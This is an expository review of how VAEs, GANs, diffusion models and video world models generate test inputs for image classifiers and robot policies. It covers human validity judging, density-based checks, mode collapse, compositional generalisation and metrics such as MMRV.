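Image editors can also change a person's skin colour when the instruction doesn't mention it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors with such instructions, which asked them to show people in various occupations and circumstances. AI graders judged that the skin had become lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the images, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for white people. Human raters also saw a difference between racial groups, but they judged the average lightening to be slight,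 at about 3.2 on a five-point scale where 3 means no change. Describing the person's features in the instruction reduced unwanted changes of apparent race in the only editor tested for this.

Discarding bad edits helps, but it can remove most of the pairs. Jung and colleagues made their pairs with an older diffusion-based editor, InstructPix2Pix, and had five people check each one. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA passed, and 144 of 632 from another collection. A separate group of five people then found that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same about 96 per cent of the time in the CelebA set and 94 per cent in the other. Jung and colleagues allowed makeup to vary because the editor tended to remove it when making women look like men.

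An editor can also fail by changing too little. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attempt to add beards to women's faces, a combination rare in CelebA. The diffusion model kept the original features instead. A tester who did not look at the images could easily conclude that beards have no effect on a classifier's output for women's faces.

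## Test images from VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, judged by people

The face studies needed people to confirm what each generated image showed. Human judgement matters even more when a search selects images because a classifier seems to get them wrong. If the search turns a 9 into a 4 and the classifier labels it 4, the test records an error although the classifier is right. To measure how often this happens, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, then had people label every image that appeared to expose a failure.

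### How the search works

The tested classifiers recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) and 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet). For ImageNet, the researchers generated only teddy bears and pizzas, so there were five tasks in all.

For each task, each generator produced 100 starting images, or *seeds*. The VAE made each seed by encoding and decoding a real test image. The GAN took a random code and a class label, and the diffusion model took random noise and a written prompt. The researchers dropped any seed that the classifier misclassified, since they were looking for small changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

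The search tries to lower a score called *fitness*:

fitness(x) = c_expected(x) − max over i ≠ expected of c_i(x)

Here c_i(x) is the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class i, and the expected class is the class of the seed. If the seed is a 9 and the classifier gives 0.70 to "9" and 0.20 to "4", its next choice, the fitness is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If a changed version gets 0.40 for "9" and 0.45 for "4", the fitness falls to −0.05 and the classifier labels the image a 4.

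The search is a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates and recombines the best ones:

1. Add random noise to the seed's latent code to make 25 variants.
2. Decode the variants, run the classifier on them and calculate their fitness.
3. If any fitness is negative, save the image with the lowest value and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the ten codes with the lowest fitness.
5. Make 15 new codes. For each one, join the start of one kept code to the end of another, then add noise.
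6. Return to step 2, for up to 250 rounds.

When a round brings no improvement, the search doubles the size of the noise, then resets it to the original size once fitness improves. The search also keeps each number in the code within the range seen during the generator's training, which preliminary experiments showed was essential for getting valid images. The researchers tried two initial noise sizes, one ten times the other.

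### From apparent failures to usable tests

Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people online and had two of them judge each image. Each person chose the class the image showed or said that it showed nothing from the domain. An image counted as valid only if both people placed it in the domain. A valid image was usable as a test if it still showed the seed's class.

The table follows the images from seed to usable test at the larger noise size.

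| Task | Generator | Seeds classified correctly | Apparent failures | Valid | Valid with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
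| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search found 1,104 apparent failures across all five tasks. People judged 687 of the images valid, and only 363 of those still had the right label, so about two thirds of the apparent failures were unusable.

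With the VAE on MNIST, the search changed the classifier's answer for all 99 seeds. People recognised a digit in 73 of the images, but in 37 of those 73 it was not the digit the search had started from. The other 36 were real errors by the classifier.

Ranking the generators by raw failure counts can also give the wrong order. On images of house numbers, the diffusion model produced more apparent failures than any other generator (95) but the fewest usable ones (4).

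The smaller noise size produced far fewer failures in some tasks. With the VAE on MNIST it produced four, of which two were usable. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the generators that larger changes ruin more images. But in at least one case, house numbers from the diffusion model, the larger noise raised the number of apparent failures from 66 to 95 and cut the number of usable images from 15 to 4.

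### Simple images, complex images and cost

A VAE is good enough for MNIST. It produced slightly fewer usable images than the GAN, but the two did not differ significantly in their rates of valid images or correct labels.

On photographs, most of the VAE's images are rejected before the search begins, because the classifier recognised only 39 of its 100 CIFAR-10 seeds and 14 of its 100 teddy bears. The images are blurred because a short latent code cannot record every detail of a photograph, and the decoder does best in training by filling in missing details with something like an average of the possibilities. A slightly blurred 7 is still readable, since digits are a few strokes on a black background, but a small blurred photograph may not show whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

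The few VAE teddy bears that the classifier initially read correctly needed an average of only 1.4 rounds of search, compared with 6.6 for the diffusion model. Maryam and colleagues credit the VAE's smoother latent space, but these seeds may already have been close to being misread, since the classifier had misread the other 86.

The diffusion model did much better on photographs, but it had also been trained on more data. The VAEs and GANs were trained on the same images as the classifier under test, while the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, could already generate many kinds of images before the researchers fine-tuned it for each task. Its results don't separate the effect of the design from that of the extra training data. The earlier training may also have hurt its performance on MNIST, where it had to adapt from colour pictures to small grey ones.

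The head start also makes training times hard to compare. On one graphics card, the VAE took 6 minutes to train for MNIST and the GAN took 9, while fine-tuning the diffusion model took almost 7 hours. For ImageNet, the VAE took 42 hours and the GAN took 15 days. Fine-tuning the diffusion model took half an hour, but that covered only two of the 1,000 classes and didn't include the original training.

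Diffusion takes about 1 to 2 seconds to generate an image, while the VAEs take 12 milliseconds or less. At those speeds, generating the images for the whole CIFAR-10 search at the larger noise size would take about 48 seconds with the VAE and 16 hours with the diffusion model. A tester with a VAE could start from many more photographs and still save computing time. But people would have to judge about ten apparent failures for every usable one, compared with two or three from the diffusion model, and their time may well cost more than the computing.

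### Why the search changes labels

The fitness score rewards label changes, because one easy way to lower a classifier's confidence that an image shows a 5 is to make the image look less like a 5. A good classifier makes few real errors, so a larger share of its apparent failures may come from images that have changed class or stopped making sense. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) support part of this with their own earlier finding that images that made a high-quality classifier fail were more likely to be invalid than images that made a low-quality one fail.

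Conditioning a generator on a label or a prompt does not guarantee that its images show the intended class. Of the 86 valid images the GAN generated for pizza, only 44 showed a pizza.

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the domain, even if the input is unrealistic. For an animal classifier, an oddly coloured dog is valid, but a perfect photograph of a car is not.

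The study compared five existing test generators, with 220 people as judges. The starting digit was always a 5. The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid and the percentage of valid images that kept their label. The first percentage leaves out any image on which its two judges disagreed.

| Tool and method | MNIST valid | MNIST label kept | SVHN valid | SVHN label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
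| DLFuzz: slight pixel changes | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| DeepXplore: stronger pixel changes | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| SINVAD: search with a VAE | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations: changes inside a GAN | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus: changes to a digit's outline | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

SINVAD made convincing house numbers, but hardly any were still 5s. Riccio and Tonella suspect this is because SINVAD doesn't limit how far the code can move from the values seen in training. Maryam and colleagues' study did have such a limit, and 31 per cent of the VAE's valid house numbers kept their label at the larger noise size. The studies used different classifiers and seeds, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

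Slightly changing the pixels of an MNIST image usually leaves its label correct but produces little new. A tester who wants unfamiliar handwriting needs a generator, but the larger changes that make a generator useful can also make the label wrong.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, try to keep the seed image's label correct by limiting how far the test image's pixels can differ from the seed's. They rely on the observation that any two images with different labels in real image collections are at least some distance 2r apart. A test image less than r from its seed must then be more than r from every real image of another class. This is a good reason to keep the seed's label, but it doesn't prove that a person would agree with it. They use a VAE only to help choose the seeds and then search among small pixel changes, so they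 miss most of the variation a latent search could provide.

### Checking images with a VAE

Paying two people to judge every image is expensive. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* instead checks images with a VAE trained on the classifier's training data. For each image, the decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, and the check calculates how probable the actual pixels are under those values. Images like the training data usually get a high probability, so this probability is a rough estimate of density, or how common such images are in the training distribution.

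The researchers set a probability threshold below which the check would reject an image. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothes, and the check misclassified fewer than 1.5 per cent of either kind. They then applied their checks for MNIST and SVHN to images from three test generators. On average, the checks rejected 42 per cent of the images, including everything from one generator.

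Next, they added the VAE's probability to the objective of one generator, DeepXplore, so that it would search for images that were both likely and misclassified. From the same seeds, the modified version produced more than five times as many accepted images as the original for MNIST and over 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time to produce an accepted image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

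These gains are measured by the VAE's own standard, and standards based on other models can differ greatly. When DLFuzz generated images to test one digit classifier, the VAE rejected fewer than 1 per cent of them, while a check based on PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected all of them. Generative models can also assign higher densities to images unlike their training data than to images similar to it. For example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, may assign higher densities to images of house numbers. The researchers chose their datasets to avoid this problem.

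Riccio and Tonella compared this check and a similar one, SelfOracle, with people. The overall agreement was 78 per cent, but the checks went badly wrong in particular cases:

- People judged 75 of DeepXplore's digits valid and 18 invalid. The density check rejected 65 of the valid ones and accepted all 18 invalid ones. A little noise in the background is enough to make an image unlike MNIST, where backgrounds are completely black, but it doesn't stop anyone reading the digit.
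- DeepJanus drew house numbers in plain black and white. People could read 46 of the 76 on which they agreed, but the two checks rejected all 46.
- On ImageNet, both checks accepted every generated image, including some that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. The training photographs are so varied that the VAEs had learned to reconstruct almost any texture.

The checks measure likeness to the training data, not whether the recorded label is right. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers, so a tester who relied on the checks would have reported 100 failures. People agreed that 67 of the images were valid, and about six of these still showed a 5.

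### Steps towards another class

LATTE, the latent-anchor method of Duan and colleagues, does not use a search. It moves the code of a real image towards the code of an image from another class, the *anchor*, normally taking three of the ten equal steps between them. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a list of 512 that the generator learned in training, which helps keep the code close to those the decoder can handle.

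Each anchor gives a different direction, so one photograph can produce many tests. LATTE also generates them without feedback from the classifier. Duan and colleagues compared it with SINVAD and Mimicry, which searches the latent space of a GAN. All three started from the same 100 images and generated 10,000 tests from each. The table gives Duan and colleagues' failure counts, averaged over ten runs. A failure is a test that changed the classifier's answer.

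| Classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 on MNIST | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

On MNIST, LATTE took about 9 seconds to generate 10,000 tests and Mimicry about 38, not counting the time to train the generators.

Nobody checked whether these images kept their labels. Duan and colleagues measured how much the images had changed using DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of visual features. They calculated the distance between each original and its test image as one minus the cosine similarity of their features. LATTE had the lowest average distance on all three datasets, including 0.11 on MNIST, compared with 0.13 for SINVAD and 0.16 for Mimicry.

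This is evidence that LATTE changes the images less than competing methods do, but no distance on this scale marks where one digit becomes another. For example, closing the top of a 4 changes few pixels but may turn it into a 9. LATTE is also designed to move images towards another class, so some label changes are expected. Taking more steps produced more failures but also moved the images further from the originals.

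The anchor may not have caused all of the changed answers. LATTE compares the answer for the decoded image with the answer for the original photograph, and encoding and decoding can lose detail even if the code doesn't move. In Maryam and colleagues' study, this loss alone left a classifier unable to recognise most of the VAE's CIFAR-10 images. LATTE's generator reconstructs images better than a plain VAE does, but a test with zero steps would show how many failures occur without the anchor.

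Duan and colleagues also ran LATTE with pairs of classifiers and counted the images on which the two disagreed. This avoids the label problem, because when a valid image has only one right label, at least one of two different answers must be wrong. On house numbers, LATTE found 4,991 disagreements in 10,000 images, compared with 2,463 for CIT4DNN, the tool that aims to cover the latent space. But someone still has to check that the images are valid, and the method misses every error that both classifiers make.

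### Getting more usable images

One way to improve the yield is to keep codes closer to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with Mimicry's GAN, using the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w is a latent code, w̄ is the average code and ψ is a number up to 1. At ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40 per cent of the way to the average.

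Two people judged whether each of 25 images per setting was a valid example of its intended class, which checks both the image's validity and its label. On MNIST, 11 of the 25 passed without the adjustment and 20 passed at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17. With so few images, the best value of ψ is uncertain. The MNIST images also became more alike, with their average perceptual difference falling from 0.194 to 0.152. This is a drawback for a tester, because unusual handwriting is often what the benchmark lacks.

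People can also share the checking with a program. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects power lines and adds artificial snow, fog and rain to its photographs. Some edits produce a white-out in which even an expert could not spot a fault. Their program compares each edited image with its original on 13 measures, including a VAE's reconstruction error. A person labels some pairs to train it. The program then keeps its high-confidence decisions, sends a sample of the rest to the person, and retrains on the answers.

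The program was 97 per cent accurate on average across the company's images and a public dataset. Even when it did not repeatedly ask a person questions, using all the measures raised accuracy by an average of 15 per cent over a check that used only the VAE. Comparing an image with its original can also show that something important has disappeared, if the people who label the training pairs treat this as a fault.

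Newer generators can preserve labels well. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that edits existing images with diffusion and language models. When people checked 300 of the edited images, only one had lost its label. In driving scenes, the edits kept the road in about 99 per cent of the images checked, but kept pedestrians in only 11 of 13.

The figure of one in 300 is not comparable with Maryam and colleagues' results. The 300 images were a random sample of everything the method produced, whereas Maryam and colleagues had people judge only images that the classifier seemed to get wrong, and faulty labels are more common among those. Suppose a tester generates 3,000 images, ten of which no longer match their labels, and the classifier makes real errors on 30 of the others. If it correctly recognises what the ten mislabelled images show, the test will report 40 failures, a quarter of them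 false.

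## Whether VAEs and GANs can produce cases unlike their training data

A test cannot reveal a weakness if the generator never produces cases that trigger it. Testers often train the generator on the same data as the system under test, as Maryam and colleagues did with their VAEs and GANs. If that data has no digits that are both thick and small, neither the classifier nor the generator has been trained on them. The test would then omit the cases most likely to cause failures. This is probably the most serious objection to the method, and how far it holds depends on whether generators can produce values and combinations missing from their training data.

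### Training on images with exactly three objects

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, studied whether generators produce images unlike their training data. They fixed one feature of the training images, such as the number of objects, and let the others vary at random, an approach they borrowed from experiments on human perception. They then trained a generator and measured the same feature in its output. Three people counted the objects, and programs measured colour, size and position. The training sets had 100,000 to a million images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the results.

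When every training image showed three objects, both GANs and VAEs typically produced images with two to five objects. When every training image showed six coloured dots, the output had four to nine dots. Size and location stayed much closer to their training values.

When the training images had two values of a feature, the generators' output depended on how far apart the values were. After training on discs that were 30 or 40 per cent red, the generators most often produced discs about 35 per cent red, which no training image had shown. After training on discs that were 30 or 90 per cent red, they produced discs clustered around each of the two values.

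Generators can produce values between those in their training data and values slightly outside the trained range. For example, a generator trained only on images of three objects may add objects the tester didn't ask for. If the tester assumes that every image shows three, the test will count a correct answer of "five" as an error. The generator also strays only slightly from its training range, so a tester who needs images of 20 objects won't get them from it.

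### New combinations of familiar features

Zhao and colleagues also trained generators on a random selection of combinations. The discs could have any of five sizes, 81 positions and five proportions of red, which gives 2,025 combinations. Another dataset showed three-digit numbers made from MNIST digits, which gives 1,000. Generators trained on 10 or 20 combinations reproduced those almost exactly. With about 100, they also produced many new ones. A network eight times as large gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference.

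A third experiment used rendered scenes of two objects. One pair of shapes, such as a ring and a cone, appeared in only about a quarter of the possible colourings in the training data. The generator rarely produced that pair in a new colouring when there were four shape pairs and four colourings, but with nine of each, it produced the pair in all the colourings almost evenly.

In the worked example, the training data covered 40 of the 125 kinds of digit. Generators trained on 20 combinations memorised them, while those trained on 100 produced many new ones. Because 40 lies between these, a tester could not assume that the other 85 kinds would appear.

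Some combinations may also be missing for a good reason. A collection might lack small, thick 8s by accident, or because their holes close up and make the digits unreadable. A generator that recombines features freely may fill both kinds of gap, so someone has to remove the unreadable digits.

These results support using VAEs and GANs to make new combinations and, within narrow limits, new values, but not new rules or goals, which were not part of the training.

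### Content that goes missing

The generators in these experiments reproduced nearly all of their training combinations, but Zhao and colleagues had chosen a type of GAN that made this more likely. They rejected DCGAN, an earlier design, because it showed too much *mode collapse*, in which a generator covers only some of the variety in its training data.

A common way to measure mode collapse, in which a GAN fails to produce some of the kinds of cases in its training data, is to stack three MNIST digits as the red, green and blue layers of one image, which gives 1,000 possible triples. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports that a DCGAN produced only 99 of them, and two other designs produced 16 and about 49. *PacGAN* (2017) proposes giving the discriminator two images at once, so that it can detect when they are too similar. According to *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial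 Networks* (2022), this method produces all 1,000 triples.

In that test, every triple is equally common. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) shows that when some categories are much rarer than others, a GAN can fail to produce whole categories, even if there are only ten. This is a particular problem for testers, who often want a generator because the benchmark has too few rare cases.

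*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes one likely reason GANs leave out some kinds of images. Training tends to penalise implausible images heavily but omissions only mildly. For example, the discriminator can't detect from a convincing picture of a bedroom that the generator never draws wardrobes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing content in realistic scenes. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes of object, and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. They summarised the difference as

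FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those counts vary together. The distance between two samples of real bedroom images was 5.57. Among three GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance from real images was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN's images had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

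A Progressive GAN trained on images of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues took real photographs and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, and possibly more, so the generator cannot produce anything that they cannot. In the reconstructed photographs, large human figures were missing entirely rather than distorted or blurred. The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that it did not cause these omissions.

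Such omissions can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a driving system fails in 30 per cent of scenes with a pedestrian and 1 per cent of the others. If 20 per cent of real scenes have a pedestrian, the system fails in 6.8 per cent of real scenes. If only 2 per cent of generated scenes have one, the measured failure rate is about 1.6 per cent. A tester who counts the scenes with pedestrians can correct for this by giving them more weight, unless the generator produces none.

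General quality scores are a poor substitute for counting how often each kind of case appears. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes an experiment that started with 1,000 generated images of each digit and gradually replaced the images of other digits with images of zeros. Standard precision and recall scores did not change until only zeros were left. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that BigGAN and small diffusion models changed the frequency of attributes more than large diffusion models did, although all the models had similar image quality scores.

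### How far a GAN image can be steered

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far a tester can push a chosen attribute. They mainly used BigGAN, which had trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Instead of collecting human ratings, they found each direction in latent space by imitating a simple edit. To zoom in, for example, the edit crops the middle of a generated image and enlarges it. The direction w is the one that minimises

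E[L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))]

where α is the size of the change and L measures the difference between the two images.

Small steps worked well, but beyond an eightfold zoom or a vertical shift of about 150 pixels, the images became less realistic and further steps had less effect. The limits also varied by subject. The direction that turned red sports cars blue left fire engines red, and nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs were red. Blue fire engines exist, and a tester might well want to know whether a classifier recognises them.

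Across 100 categories, the researchers could achieve larger changes where the training photographs varied more. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.60, depending on the attribute and on whether the path through latent space was straight or curved. Variety therefore accounted for roughly 8 to 36 per cent of the differences between categories in achievable change. StyleGAN produced green faces, although its training photographs contained none.

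The fire engine results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results on rendered scenes, where the generator gave a shape colours it had never had in training. This may be because shape and colour were nearly independent in those scenes, while in photographs an object's colour is often strongly tied to its category. If so, success on simple scenes is weak evidence that a generator will recombine the attributes of photographs.

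### Whether diffusion models do better

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* with diffusion models trained from scratch on simple shapes. These models take the desired value as an input, so the experiment measures whether the images have the value a tester requests. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

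| Attribute | Training range | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4 | 29.7 |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45 to 315 degrees | 100 | 68.0 |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | not tested | 52.5 |

The models usually drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Results also varied between models that differed only in their random seed. Four of ten handled almost every unseen angle, while three failed badly near the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help.

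Models handled new combinations of familiar values better when the training data covered enough of the possible combinations. Models trained on 25 per cent of the combinations of colour and count drew the right number of objects in 38.2 per cent of images of unseen combinations, compared with 97.4 per cent for models trained on 75 per cent. For colour and shape, every model succeeded once shapes appeared in an average of six or more colours in the training data. Combinations of shape and count remained difficult even at 75 per cent coverage, mostly because the objects touched and merged.

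Asking a generator for an unfamiliar value of one attribute can also make it get other attributes wrong, even when their values are familiar. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour, requesting a position outside the training range reduced accuracy on shape from 100 to 32 per cent. A tester might then attribute a classifier's errors to the object's position when the generator had also drawn the wrong shape.

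*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used rendered scenes with 100 combinations of two attributes and withheld between 10 and 80 of them from training. Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as more were withheld. Pairing colours with objects was easiest, counting was harder, and placing one object at a given angle from another was hardest. When asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one.

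Jeong and colleagues found that more training images helped on unseen combinations, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding images of the same colours and shapes. Jeong and colleagues tried a much wider range, from 10,000 to 100,000 images, which may explain the difference. In both studies, covering more combinations helped.

A correct image may also be a copy of a training image. In a separate counting experiment, Jeong and colleagues' models were almost perfect after training on 2,000 images because they had memorised them. Accuracy dropped with 10,000 and 50,000 images and recovered with 100,000. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's output can become unusually similar to its training data while its error on held-out data is still falling. Testers should therefore compare generated cases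 with the nearest training images, since testing a system on near-copies reveals little about how it handles new cases.

These limits are not inherent to diffusion. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied models that could draw more objects than any training image contained. In those models, each instruction affected only a limited part of the image. Imposing this restriction on a model that had failed to draw the extra objects enabled it to succeed.

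### Ways to fill the gaps

The most direct remedy is to train the generator on a wider range of data than the system under test was trained on. This works best for testing small classifiers, because a large pretrained system may have been trained on more than the generator. Wider data also doesn't guarantee control over what the generator produces. Sethi and colleagues tried eight pretrained image models, and none did better than chance at matching a requested size. The best model placed objects correctly 89 per cent of the time but drew the right number only 58 per cent of the time.

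Jahanian and colleagues made the training data more varied with less effort by editing the images, for example by shifting or enlarging them. This allowed larger realistic changes to MNIST digits, but none of their methods worked on CIFAR-10. Editing also adds only changes that someone can already program, and a tester could often make the same edits directly to the test images.

Another option is to combine attributes that the generator has learned separately. Let P₀ be the distribution of ordinary images, P₁ the distribution with one attribute and P₂ the distribution with another. If the attributes act independently, the distribution with both is

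P(x) ∝ P₁(x) P₂(x) / P₀(x)

For instance, P₁ might contain living rooms with a white couch and P₂ living rooms with a painting on the wall. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary diffusion models often cannot sample from such a combination, even when the formula is correct. If the combined images are rare in all of the original distributions, the model was rarely trained to remove noise from similar images, so its estimates are poor. A method that corrects other sampling errors made these estimation errors worse. Diffusion models may therefore be least reliable at generating the combinations a tester most needs.

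Giving each attribute its own part of the latent code may not solve this either. *Imagine the Unseen World* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which models with separate codes still failed to generalise to new combinations of attributes.

A tester can also sample codes from sparse regions of the latent space, where unusual cases are more common. This is likely to produce more invalid images, since Merabishvili and colleagues got more usable digits by moving codes towards the average. Sampling these regions also cannot recover content that the generator has lost, such as people, because no code produces it.

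Hand-written scripts avoid many of these problems. A script can draw nine circles as easily as seven, and it records the right answer exactly. Sethi and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues both used scripts to make their training images for this reason. But someone has to program every attribute, and the script will omit any they didn't think of. Scripted images meant to look like photographs may also look artificial. A tester could use a script to set the number and position of objects and a generator to add textures and backgrounds, but would still have to check that the generator had not moved, merged or removed any objects.

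## Robot tests run inside generated video

A small generator often cannot produce tests that are new to the system under test, because both learned from the same data. Large video models have learned from far more data, and robotics researchers now use them to generate tests, mainly because this is faster than running physical trials. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GigaWorld-1* that 2,500 trials of one robot model, OpenVLA, took 100 hours of human work, and that testers cannot return a real scene to exactly the same state each time.

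A robot's *policy* is the trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A developer can test a policy without a robot by using a world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after each movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used this method in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team built its world model on the video generator Veo 2 and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

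### From a photograph to a scored episode

The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. A test in an altered scene runs as follows.

1. An image editor, Nano Banana, changes a photograph from the overhead camera to fit a written description. For example, it adds a pink brush to a table that holds a banana and a bowl. The researchers change the instruction too, so that the robot has to put the brush in the bowl instead of the banana.
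2. A version of Veo 2 generates the other three camera views from the edited photograph.
3. The policy receives the four views and the instruction, and plans one second of movement.
4. Another version of Veo 2 takes the current views and the planned robot poses, and generates the video that follows.
5. The policy receives the new images and plans again. This continues until the episode has lasted eight seconds.
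6. A person watches the video and records success or failure.

For an unedited scene, the test starts at step 3 with real images from all four cameras. The test is *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy reacts to the results of its own movements, so a mistake early in the video can affect everything after it.

Veo 2 is a diffusion model that removes noise from compressed video rather than from pixels. An autoencoder first compresses the video into latent codes, and a second network learns to remove noise from those codes. This design keeps the encoder and decoder of the early methods but uses diffusion to produce new codes. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field arrived at this approach. Some early video models were GANs, but mode collapse limited the range of futures they could show. Researchers then turned to VAEs, and many recent systems use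 a VAE to compress the frames before diffusion begins.

### Measuring agreement with real robots

The DeepMind researchers began with scenes similar to those in the training data. They tested eight versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a compartment of a box. Across 80 pairs of scene and instruction, they varied the objects' positions, the other items on the table and the backdrop. They also rephrased, misspelled or translated some of the instructions.

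They used two measures to compare the generated tests with the real ones. The first is the *Pearson correlation*, r, which measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. r is 1 when the rates lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The second is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, which measures errors in the order of the policies:

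MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Here n is the number of policies. V(i, j) is the gap between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The formula takes the largest V(i, j) for each policy i and averages these values over all the policies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced MMRV because a simple count of swapped pairs gives every swap the same weight. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well matters little, and the real difference between them may only be noise.

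Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 50 per cent of real trials, and three simulators predict the following rates.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Policy C | 50% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Pearson r | | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Simulator Y swaps B and C, which are 10 points apart. The worst violation is 0.10 for B, 0.10 for C and 0 for A, so the MMRV, which is the average of the three, is 0.07. Simulator Z swaps A and B, which are 20 points apart, so its MMRV is twice as high.

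All three simulators underestimate success rates by about 32 points on average, yet X scores perfectly on both measures. Some studies therefore report a third measure. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for surgical robots, reports the average of predicted minus real success, and *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) reports the average size of the error.

The Veo results resemble those of simulator X. The system ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real rates but were too low.

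### Four changes to the scene

The researchers then changed one attribute of the scene at a time:

- *Background*: a red, green or blue cloth on the table.
- *Small distractor*: a soft toy 3 to 4 inches long.
- *Large distractor*: a soft toy 10 to 12 inches long.
- *New object*: something unfamiliar that the robot has to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

The policies' training data did not include the soft toys or the new objects. Veo 2 was trained on a large, general collection of video before it was trained on robots, and that collection probably included many similar things. The scenes were therefore further out-of-distribution for the policies than for Veo 2.

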